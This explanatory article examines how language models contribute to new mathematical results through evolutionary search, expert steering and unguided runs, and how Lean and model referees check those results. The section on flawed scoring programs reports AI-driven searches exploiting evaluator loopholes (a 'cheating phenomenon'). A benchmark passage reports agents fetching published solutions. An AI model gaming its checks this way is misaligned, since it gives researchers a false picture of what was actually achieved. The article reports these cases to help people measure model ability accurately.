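# How language models produce new mathematics: search with a checker, expert steering, and what each shows about the model's own ability

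## Open problems, language models and the ways of combining them

Since 2023 mathematicians and AI companies have used language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer open mathematical questions. The results include small improvements on old records and solutions to some previously unsolved problems. Sometimes a program tested many suggestions from a model and kept the best. Sometimes a mathematician worked with the model for months, and sometimes somebody typed in a question and waited. How much a result reveals about the model's own ability depends on which of these methods produced it.

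### What it takes to settle an open problem

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer in the literature. Nobody has read the whole literature, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left more than a thousand questions, which the website erdosproblems.com lists with their current status, and they have become a common testing ground for models. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that in October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about number 339, then marked open, and received a reference to an existing solution. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open and addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions seemed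 to be new, and the other eight were already in print.

The answer to an open problem can be a proof, a construction or a counterexample. A proof is a chain of deductions from accepted assumptions, and to show that every object of some kind has a property, it must cover all of them at once. A construction is an explicit object with a desired property, or a recipe for one. A counterexample is a construction that disproves a general claim.

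One of Erdős's favourite questions was how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid, which Erdős found in 1946, gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. These constructions show that the maximum is at least this large. An upper bound requires a proof about every possible arrangement, and the best one, from 1984, is of order $n^{4/3}$. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is close to the rescaled grid's count, at $n^{1+o(1)}$, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

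This counterexample can't be checked by direct computation, as many can. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, and the new arrangements are guaranteed to beat the grid only once δ exceeds C/log log n. With C = 1, that takes a number of points with more than $10^{30}$ digits. Nobody can count pairs in such a set, so the counterexample needed its own proof, which the model drew from algebraic number theory. Whether a problem has a verifiable target, meaning a goal that a machine can check has been met, therefore doesn't depend on whether the answer is a proof or a construction. Verifiable targets include a numerical score, a counterexample small enough to compute with, and a proof in a formal language.

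### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, software draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Since the draw is usually random, the same prompt (the text a person supplies at the start) can lead to different answers, and a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Current models also write out their working at length before they answer, and this working, over all attempts, accounts for most of the computation used on a problem.

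An agent is a model running in a loop. The model can output an instruction to use a tool, for example to run code or search for a paper. Software called the harness carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The harness also issues prompts, runs agents in parallel and stores notes.

Harnesses vary widely in size. For its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once. According to Jiang and colleagues, they produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A month later the company released hundreds of further results, most of them produced by one agent each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that these took an average of very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result. The Navier–Stokes effort used more than 6,000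 times the top of that range.

### How anyone knows that the answer is right

Language models write wrong proofs as fluently as right ones. First Proof tests models on research questions whose answers the contributors have not yet published. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run the test, told Scientific American in early 2026 that a model would offer a confident solution about 90 percent of the time, though many of those solutions were worthless.

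The easiest check to run is a model referee, a language model that judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that such referees miss many errors and flag others that do not exist. Expert readers are more reliable, but they are few and need time. An exact checker is a program that accepts only correct candidates, provided the problem is stated correctly. It may be a few lines of code for a finite construction, but for a proof it is usually written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

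Lean users write both a theorem and its proof as code, usually building on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and earlier theorems. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow. The kernel cannot test statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. If the question is translated incorrectly, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different statement.

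In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through four conditions. The formal statement has to be right, and this proof used Mathlib's, which experts had already vetted. The code has to compile, and dozens of people rebuilt it. The final theorem has to match the formal statement, which two independent tools confirmed. The proof has to be valid, and several separately written checkers checked an exported copy. The programmer Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of them, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that several are used because a bug in one will, with luck, be absent from the others. This precaution had become more pressing in 2026, when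 AI models turned out to be very good at finding such bugs.

A Lean proof can also rest on theorems that its author assumed without proving in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line formal version of the unit distance result that assumes two older theorems of number theory. A Lean proof also doesn't always settle anything new. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely autonomously, formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, but Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995.

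### Three ways of working, two scales

In a search-and-verify setup, a model proposes many candidates and an external checker scores or rejects each one. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, had a model write short programs that build sets of points, and it kept the programs whose sets scored best.

In expert-steered use, a mathematician guides the model on the specific problem while it works, by choosing directions, giving hints or rejecting errors. Alpöge's proof is an example. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

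In an unguided run, people pose the problem and give general instructions but no mathematical help afterwards. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most results in its October 2026 release came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The labels overlap, since a run can be both search-and-verify and unguided. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, got up to 8,192 attempts at each problem of a standard test, with Lean rejecting the failed proofs and nobody giving hints. It is more informative to rate each case by how much mathematical information people supply during the work and how strong the external check is.

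Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has sketched a way to measure the amount of information. In his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which collects reactions from nine mathematicians, he proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest string of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. The hint "look for a counterexample" carries about one bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof", but it carries more when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. An expert can also do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possibilities, so Gowers suggests a difficulty of something like $2^k + t$, where $t$ is the time it takes to rebuild the proof with the hints.

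He offers this as a rough idea about proofs, not as a way to audit working sessions. Still, it suggests a way to compare steering with computing, since ten bits of good advice save a search through about a thousand branches. But a search can replace the advice only if something recognises the one branch that works, so an expert's guidance matters more when the check is weaker.

There are known results for all four combinations. The table includes two cases from early 2026 not yet discussed. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, and four co-authors used a Google model to help prove a result close to Vakil's own research. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another.

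| Result | Mathematical information from people during the work | External check |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's point sets (2023) | None; people wrote the scoring program beforehand | Exact: a program scored every candidate |
| Vakil's problem (January 2026) | Much: mathematicians and model worked towards the proof together | Reading by the mathematicians themselves |
| Erdős problem 1196 (April 2026) | Little: an amateur at the keyboard | Exact: Lean, after the solution |
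| Unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | None | Reading by outside experts; later Lean, with two assumed theorems |
| Typical result of the October 2026 release | None after the prompt | Mixed: 42% came with a complete Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Much, over months | Exact: Lean, with several independent checkers |

### Where a result can come from

Possible sources of a result of this kind include the trained model, with the knowledge of the literature and reasoning skill it gained in training, and the computing budget, which allows more and longer attempts. The checker can also be a source, but only if its verdicts guide the search or determine which attempt is selected. Where experts or Lean only confirmed a finished proof, the check made the result trustworthy but did not help find it.

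The remaining source is the people who choose the problems, steer the model and select the outputs, and they contribute even when nobody steers. Gowers describes the unit distance result as the work of an AI with no human intervention after it had received the problem. That is a fair description of the run, but OpenAI's staff had picked the collection of Erdős problems on which they tried the model, and they had to notice that this output was worth sending to a referee. For the October release, the company posed about 4,000 problems, then selected and aggregated the outputs into 372 groups of results. Jiang and colleagues warn against inferring a success rate from those numbers.

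The cleanest way to learn how much a result depends on the model, the amount of computing, the checker or the expert is to change one of these and hold the others fixed. For example, a test could show whether the result still appears with a weaker model, a tenth of the tokens, no checker, or no guidance from an expert. OpenAI did part of this for the unit distance problem. After verifying the proof, it measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing.

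Most comparisons are harder to interpret. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, five systems attempted the same ten research problems with no human help during the run. A system named ProofCouncil passed nine at a total cost of 1,888 dollars. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a single call per problem, passed seven for 36 dollars. The two entries differed not only in budget but also in their models, their tools and the way their harnesses organised the work, and the scores do not show which of these differences led to the two additional passes.

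### Timeline

- December 2023: Google DeepMind publishes FunSearch, which improves the record for cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions.
- May 2025: Google DeepMind announces AlphaEvolve, which finds a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.
- October 2025: ChatGPT leads Sawhney to an existing solution of Erdős problem 339.
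- April 2026: Price solves Erdős problem 1196 with ChatGPT, by a route that surprises specialists.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents ten results on long-standing open problems.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a Lean version, that fluid motion can break down in finite time.
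- 6 October 2026: OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanies the mass release, at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, exactly six months after the unit distance announcement, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out.
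- 21 November 2026: The Lean and Mathlib communities certify Alpöge's proof as correct, after a day of checks.

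## Evolutionary search scored by a program

Some search-and-verify setups use evolutionary search, in which the model only writes programs. A scoring program, which a person writes beforehand, runs each one and scores the result, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting material for the next round. FunSearch brought this method to open problems in 2023, and Google DeepMind extended it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve. The model, the scoring program and the number of model calls are easy to vary separately in these setups.

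### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps a store of programs, each with its score. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a run, which starts with a few simple programs and then repeats one cycle. The harness picks some of the better-scoring programs as parents and puts their code into a prompt, with feedback from earlier scoring and any advice the user has written. The model returns a changed version of the code. An evaluator, ordinary code that the user normally supplies, runs the new program within a time limit and scores it. The program then joins the store, and a good score makes it a likely parent in later cycles. Many cycles run at once.

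In a made-up example, the problem is to pick as many whole numbers as possible from 1 to 20 so that no three are equally spaced. A set containing 4, 7 and 10 fails. For each pair of numbers in a proposed set, the evaluator checks whether the number halfway between them is also in the set. If it finds one, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the size of the set.

Suppose the store holds a program that goes through the numbers in increasing order and keeps each one that doesn't complete an equally spaced triple. It keeps 1 and 2, drops 3, keeps 4 and 5, drops 6 to 9, and ends with 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14, for a score of 8. The harness selects this program as a parent, and the model proposes a small edit that moves 3, 4 and 5 to the end of the order. The edited program keeps 1, 2, 6, 7, 9, 14, 15, 18 and 20, then drops 3, 4 and 5 because each would complete a triple. The evaluator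 checks all 36 pairs, finds none whose halfway number is in the set, and returns a score of 9. The edited program then goes into the store with that score.

A different edit, counting down from 20, would have produced the mirror image of the first set and scored 8 again. A failed edit like this uses only one model call and one scoring run. A computer can confirm that 9 is the maximum by trying all 1,048,576 subsets of the numbers from 1 to 20. The numbers from 1 to 200 have about $10^{60}$ subsets, which is too many to try, but the evaluator can still score any one of them immediately.

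An alternative is to change the set directly, one number at a time, which a computer does far faster than a model writes code. Georgiev and colleagues prefer programs, arguing that many of the best objects can be described in short code, while the many mediocre ones where direct search gets stuck often can't. But when scoring is fast, direct search is hard to beat using only programs that construct the set. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model therefore writes programs that themselves search, each trying to improve the best object found so far within a time budget of, say, 100 seconds. One slow call to the model can then produce millions of fast trials.

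In search mode, ordinary computation does much of the searching, and the final object may come from a chain of specialised programs that are hard to interpret. In a second mode, called generalizer mode, the model must write one program that solves the problem for every size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. Programs generalised better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small n.

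### What FunSearch did before

FunSearch already ran this cycle, with a smaller model and much shorter programs. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison from AlphaEvolve's original white paper, and these are its main points:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
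| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Model outputs used | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Wider context and feedback |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Yes |

The fall from millions of outputs to thousands can't be credited to the model alone, because many other things changed between the two systems. The last row is better evidence of what the model contributed. If a larger model brought FunSearch no benefit, then the model only had to supply plausible variations on a short function, and the scoring program picked out the good ones. The quality of the suggestions began to matter once a candidate could be hundreds of lines long.

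### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They report in the abstract that the system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In the body of the paper they are slightly more cautious, writing that it matched or nearly matched the existing bounds in many cases, and they list the problems on which it fell short of published results.

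Some of the improvements are small. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the question is how few points it can have. In one version, the coordinates are remainders after division by a prime p, so that three-dimensional space has only $p^3$ points. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

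points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so the new construction refines the known one without changing its leading behaviour.

The evaluator had tested the construction on many primes, but no finite number of tests could show that it works for all of them. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

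The four-dimensional set was close to one in a published paper. Up to a trivial change of variables, the two were identical outside a three-dimensional part of the space. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve that paper and regard the result as a good example of the system finding deep structure. It may be, but the paper could have been in the model's training data, so leaving it out of the prompt doesn't settle whether the system found the structure itself.

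The failures follow from how the method works. An example bounds a quantity from only one side, and AlphaEvolve isn't built to prove the bound on the other side. It also did poorly when small improvements didn't change the score. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, the natural score is the number of touching cylinders. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster, because it also rewarded arrangements that were nearly right. The made-up problem above has the same weakness, since many different programs score exactly 8.

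Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it's probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also concede that experts using traditional methods could likely have matched some of the improvements, but AlphaEvolve let a small team go through dozens of problems without a specialist supervising each one.

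### What a hint in the prompt is worth

A person can write mathematical knowledge into the prompt before such a run starts. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than by a non-specialist, and that insightful advice almost always led to significantly better results. Those are impressions from many runs, in which the users, prompts and effort presumably varied together, but one experiment isolates the effect of expert knowledge more cleanly.

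One experiment concerned Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. Every point of the space must lie on a line whose other points are all in the set and, as with Kakeya sets, the aim is to use as few points as possible. In a plane with $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ of them. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of $q\log q$. The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time telling AlphaEvolve that a set of the known size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later found several that matched the known size up to lower-order terms.

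For q = 101², or 10,201, $q^{3/2}$ is about 1.03 million, while $q\log q$ is about 94,000. The sentence that made the difference gave a target but no method. It is a short hint by the measure Gowers proposed, but it changed the kind of construction the search found, perhaps by leading the model towards published constructions of that size. The researchers could give this hint because the answer was known. On an open problem, an expert can only guess at the right target, and a wrong guess might make the search look for something that doesn't exist.

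In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces of high degree, which Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument, and this version beat the best known construction. The new bound is therefore a human result that started from AlphaEvolve's suggestion, and a count of problems on which AlphaEvolve "improved the record" could include it or leave it out.

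### How much the model matters

Georgiev and colleagues also ran the same loop with a weaker model. The problem was to find a non-negative function, with area 1 over an interval of length 1/2, whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak. A constant function gives a peak of 2. Earlier work had shown that the lowest possible peak lies between 1.28 and 1.50992, so any function with a peak below 1.50992 improves the upper bound.

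One comparison used 20 runs with an expensive model and 50 with a cheap one, which cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The expensive model made better suggestions, and the cheap one needed about twice as many calls. If the calls are of similar length, the cheap model still costs only about a seventh to a fifteenth as much overall. Running the cheapest model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars.

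So on this problem a stronger model saved steps but wasn't necessary. On the Nikodym problem, however, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that a weaker model adds variety, though its ideas are worse on average. If so, the loop can benefit even from a model's bad ideas, which is evidence against the view that a good final result reflects the quality of the model's reasoning at each step.

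In another test they varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. With more threads, the search reached the record sooner but used more model calls in total, since each thread makes its own. The results, averaged over 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20, were noisy.

Both experiments keep the evolutionary loop. A test of what the loop adds would give the same model the same number of calls, show it no earlier programs or scores, and keep the best answer. If this plain sampling did as well, the loop would be unnecessary, and the result would come from the model's first guesses and the evaluator's choice of the best one. If it did much worse, feedback would account for much of the result. The price comparison can't distinguish these cases, because the cheap model also received feedback.

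### Flaws in the scoring program

An evolutionary search optimises the score, which is only as good as the code that computes it. If the evaluator for the made-up problem counted the entries in a list and looked only for triples with a spacing above zero, a program that returned the number 1 a thousand times would score 1,000. Once somebody notices the flaw, it is easy to fix by making the evaluator remove duplicates before counting and reject anything that isn't a whole number from 1 to 20.

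Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their runs. One source was an evaluator that tested only selected points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. For example, the function x(x − ½) equals 0, 0 and ½ at 0, ½ and 1, so it passes a test at those points, but it equals −1/16 at ¼. Adding test points shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't eliminate them. A reliable fix is to prove a limit on how far the function can fall between the points, or to allow only functions that a finite test can check completely. For example, a step function with finitely many steps is never negative if none of its steps is.

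Another source was scoring that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. The search can raise its score by finding inputs on which the model errs, and a finer grid doesn't help because the errors come from the model. A milder problem, which involved no error in the code, was that the search sometimes settled on trivial solutions that met the evaluator's criteria but were of no interest. The researchers had to design a score that steered the search away from them.

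Flaws in the scoring program don't mean that the published constructions are wrong, because a final object can be given a slower, stricter check, which only has to be run once. The flaws matter more for the computing budget, since a search that has found a loophole uses its remaining calls to exploit it.

### Benchmarks with automatic checks

Automatic scoring also lets researchers test models on problems whose answers nobody knows. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. A model must submit its answer as a short Python function. Some problems require an object that beats a published record, and others require one that nobody has yet found, such as a matrix of a certain size with special properties. A program can completely check the answers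 to both kinds.

The largest group of problems involves finding an exact formula for a number that is known only approximately, such as an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. A formula passes if it agrees with a precise reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as are certain. A submitted function could cheat by computing the integral numerically and returning the digits. Wang and colleagues therefore show at most five significant figures in the prompt, and a language model inspects each submission for forbidden steps such as numerical integration or constants typed in by hand. The inspector can make mistakes, and agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not proof. Wang and colleagues treat formulas that pass as high-confidence conjectures.

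Most leading models score under 10 percent on HorizonMath. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced three new results that either answered an open question or beat the published record. HorizonMath's pipeline checks proposed answers but doesn't generate new candidates from them, so a current model can sometimes make such a discovery without an evolutionary loop. The low scores aren't comparable with AlphaEvolve's high rate of matched records. HorizonMath excludes problems that standard numerical optimisation can solve, on which AlphaEvolve does well, and AlphaEvolve's 67 problems included some that were already solved.

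Another difficulty is that agents can look up the answers when a benchmark uses recently solved problems. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 200 research problems with Lean statements, of which 110 were resolved in 2026 and 90 are still open. They tested seven agents on 50 of these problems and accepted only formal proofs that passed two checkers. Without access to the literature, no agent solved more than 7 of the 40 resolved problems in the test, and most of those successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With web access, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

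The exact checker correctly accepted all 27 proofs, but those results gave a misleading picture of the ability to discover them. Yao and colleagues also had to remove answers from their own materials, because at least 35 of the public files they had taken problem statements from recorded the solution, and comments in 47 files hinted at it. For half of the 110 resolved problems, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same developer may in effect have seen the solution, so the benchmark excludes those problems for that model.

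### A counterexample that fits in three lines

The gap between finding and checking is unusually wide in the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. Such a map can be reversed near any point where its Jacobian determinant, which is computed from its derivatives, isn't zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

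On 19 July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample for n = 3. It sends (x, y, z) to the three values

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
f_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
f_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

Two computations confirm it. One is the determinant, which takes nine derivatives and some algebra. At the origin, only the terms z, y and 2x matter, so it is easy to calculate by hand and equals −2. A computer algebra program shows that all the terms in the determinant containing x, y or z cancel, so it is −2 at every point.

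The other computation finds three different points with the same image. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The map's first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Changing the signs of x and y keeps the first coordinate the same and changes only the signs of the other two, which are 0, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The point (0, 0, −1/4) has the same image too, so the map has no inverse.

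Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that somebody had checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

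Finding such a map by trial looks hopeless. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, which gives it 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant term must be zero. Tao (2026) makes a similar comparison in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, setting 1,299 equations against the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial, and concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the example.

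A score in the style of AlphaEvolve would also have a problem. An evaluator could easily reward maps whose Jacobian determinant is nearly constant, but every reversible polynomial map already has a constant determinant. The map that sends (x, y, z) to (x, y + x², z) would get a perfect score, but it is reversible, so finding it would prove nothing. A search would probably collect such trivial solutions, and it isn't clear what score would lead it to a map that can't be reversed.

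Little is public about how the counterexample was found. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with prompting the question, and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* also reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5. Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment and has not revealed how the model arrived at the formula. The model may have derived it from theory, written a search program, or followed Alpöge's directions over many attempts. The two computations above would give the same results in each case, so they don't show how much of the idea was the model's.

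Mathew told Fortune that one can check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Mathematicians soon found an explanation. Tao starts from the multiplication of polynomials. A cubic with three different roots can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the roots can belong to the linear factor, so multiplication sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. Multiplication can still be reversed locally if the two factors have no root in common, because a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly and it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor. A pair has five coefficients, which two equations reduce to three free coordinates. After a change of variables, the result is Alpöge's map. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why three coordinates describe the remaining pairs so neatly.

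Others extended the example. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family one day after the announcement and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days later. It also constructs counterexamples in which arbitrarily many points typically share an image. Arno van den Essen, who had written a book on the conjecture in 2000, then described an elementary route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and thanked a colleague in the acknowledgements for sending the original one. Everyone who gave these explanations already had the answer, so the explanations show that a short route exists but not whether Fable took it.

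## Repeated attempts and the quality of the checker

In the simplest search-and-verify setup, a model tries the same problem many times from scratch, with no evolutionary loop, and a checker picks out the attempts that succeed. The outcome depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and how reliably the checker separates right answers from wrong ones.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability p. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The coverage, which is the probability that at least one of them is correct, is therefore

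$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but coverage reaches 63 percent with 1,000 attempts and 99.3 percent with 5,000. A proof found this way shows that the model can produce it, though only in a small fraction of attempts.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is true only in a limited sense. Fresh runs from the same prompt use separate random draws, but they share the model and the prompt, so they also share the model's blind spots. If a proof needs an idea that the model never proposes, p is 0 and more attempts won't help. For an open problem, nobody knows p in advance, so each failure is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail too. If the model has a 1 percent chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half, the average chance is 0.5 percent. Putting that average into the formula gives a coverage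 of 99.3 percent after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is about 50 percent. Attempts also influence one another directly if the harness passes notes between them, which can spread a good idea or an early mistake.

The same effect slows progress on a mixed set of problems. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems where p is 0.1 for 10, 0.001 for 30 and zero for the other 60, the average p is 0.0103.

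| Attempts per problem | Coverage if every problem had the average p | Actual share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 64% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 40% |

The model solves the 10 easy problems early, and further attempts on them are wasted. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts takes ten times as much compute and solves six more problems. The formula therefore can't be used to extrapolate from a success rate measured with few attempts unless the problems are about equally hard.

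### When the checker makes mistakes

Coverage only tells whether a correct answer is somewhere in the pile, and something still has to find it. Two numbers describe a fallible checker. The true-positive rate t is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and the false-positive rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Of all candidates, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. So the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

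$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a model referee accepts 90 percent of correct proofs (t = 0.9) and 1 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.01), and that one candidate in 1,000 is correct (p = 0.001). Of 100,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the referee accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 8 percent of the accepted proofs are correct, because there are so many more wrong candidates than correct ones.

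What a second referee with the same two rates adds depends on whether it makes the same errors:

| Check on 100,000 candidates, 100 of them correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two referees with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two referees that make exactly the same errors | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two referees, where the second accepts 30% of the wrong proofs that passed the first | 81 | 300 | 21% |
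| Exact checker, with every proof in a form it can read | 100 | 0 | 100% |

More attempts don't help with this, because a loop that runs until the single referee accepts a proof will stop at a wrong one about 92 percent of the time, however long it is allowed to run. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by t/f, which is 90 here, but that only raises them from 1:999 to about 1:11.

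With an exact checker, f is 0 and every accepted candidate is correct, no matter how small p is. However, the model has to write its proof in the checker's language. This can make p smaller, since an argument that a mathematician would accept may be hard to express in Lean.

### How good model referees are

Measured error rates can be far worse than in the example. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask how many accepted proofs an expert has to read for each correct one. This number is the reciprocal of the share above, or about 12 for the single referee. They deliberately tested weak models to imitate problems beyond the referee's ability. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, judged each proof 16 times, with the rejection threshold set to lose at most 5 percent of the correct proofs. On research-level problems, it rejected only 36 percent of the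 wrong ones. So f was 0.64, and acceptance multiplied the odds that a proof was correct by about 1.5.

Asking the same model more often helped only up to a point. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a given proof, but if it usually misses the error, the majority will miss it too. Nie and colleagues did better with OSVerify, a system in which a model goes through a proof in pieces and lists possible errors, and separate calls then judge whether each error is real and serious. With the same model and the same limit on lost proofs, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of the wrong proofs, and 62 percent after they trained the part that judges errors. It is apparently easier to assess a specific objection than to find one.

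With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. Classifying proofs only as correct or wrong therefore leaves out a large group of proofs with real but repairable errors.

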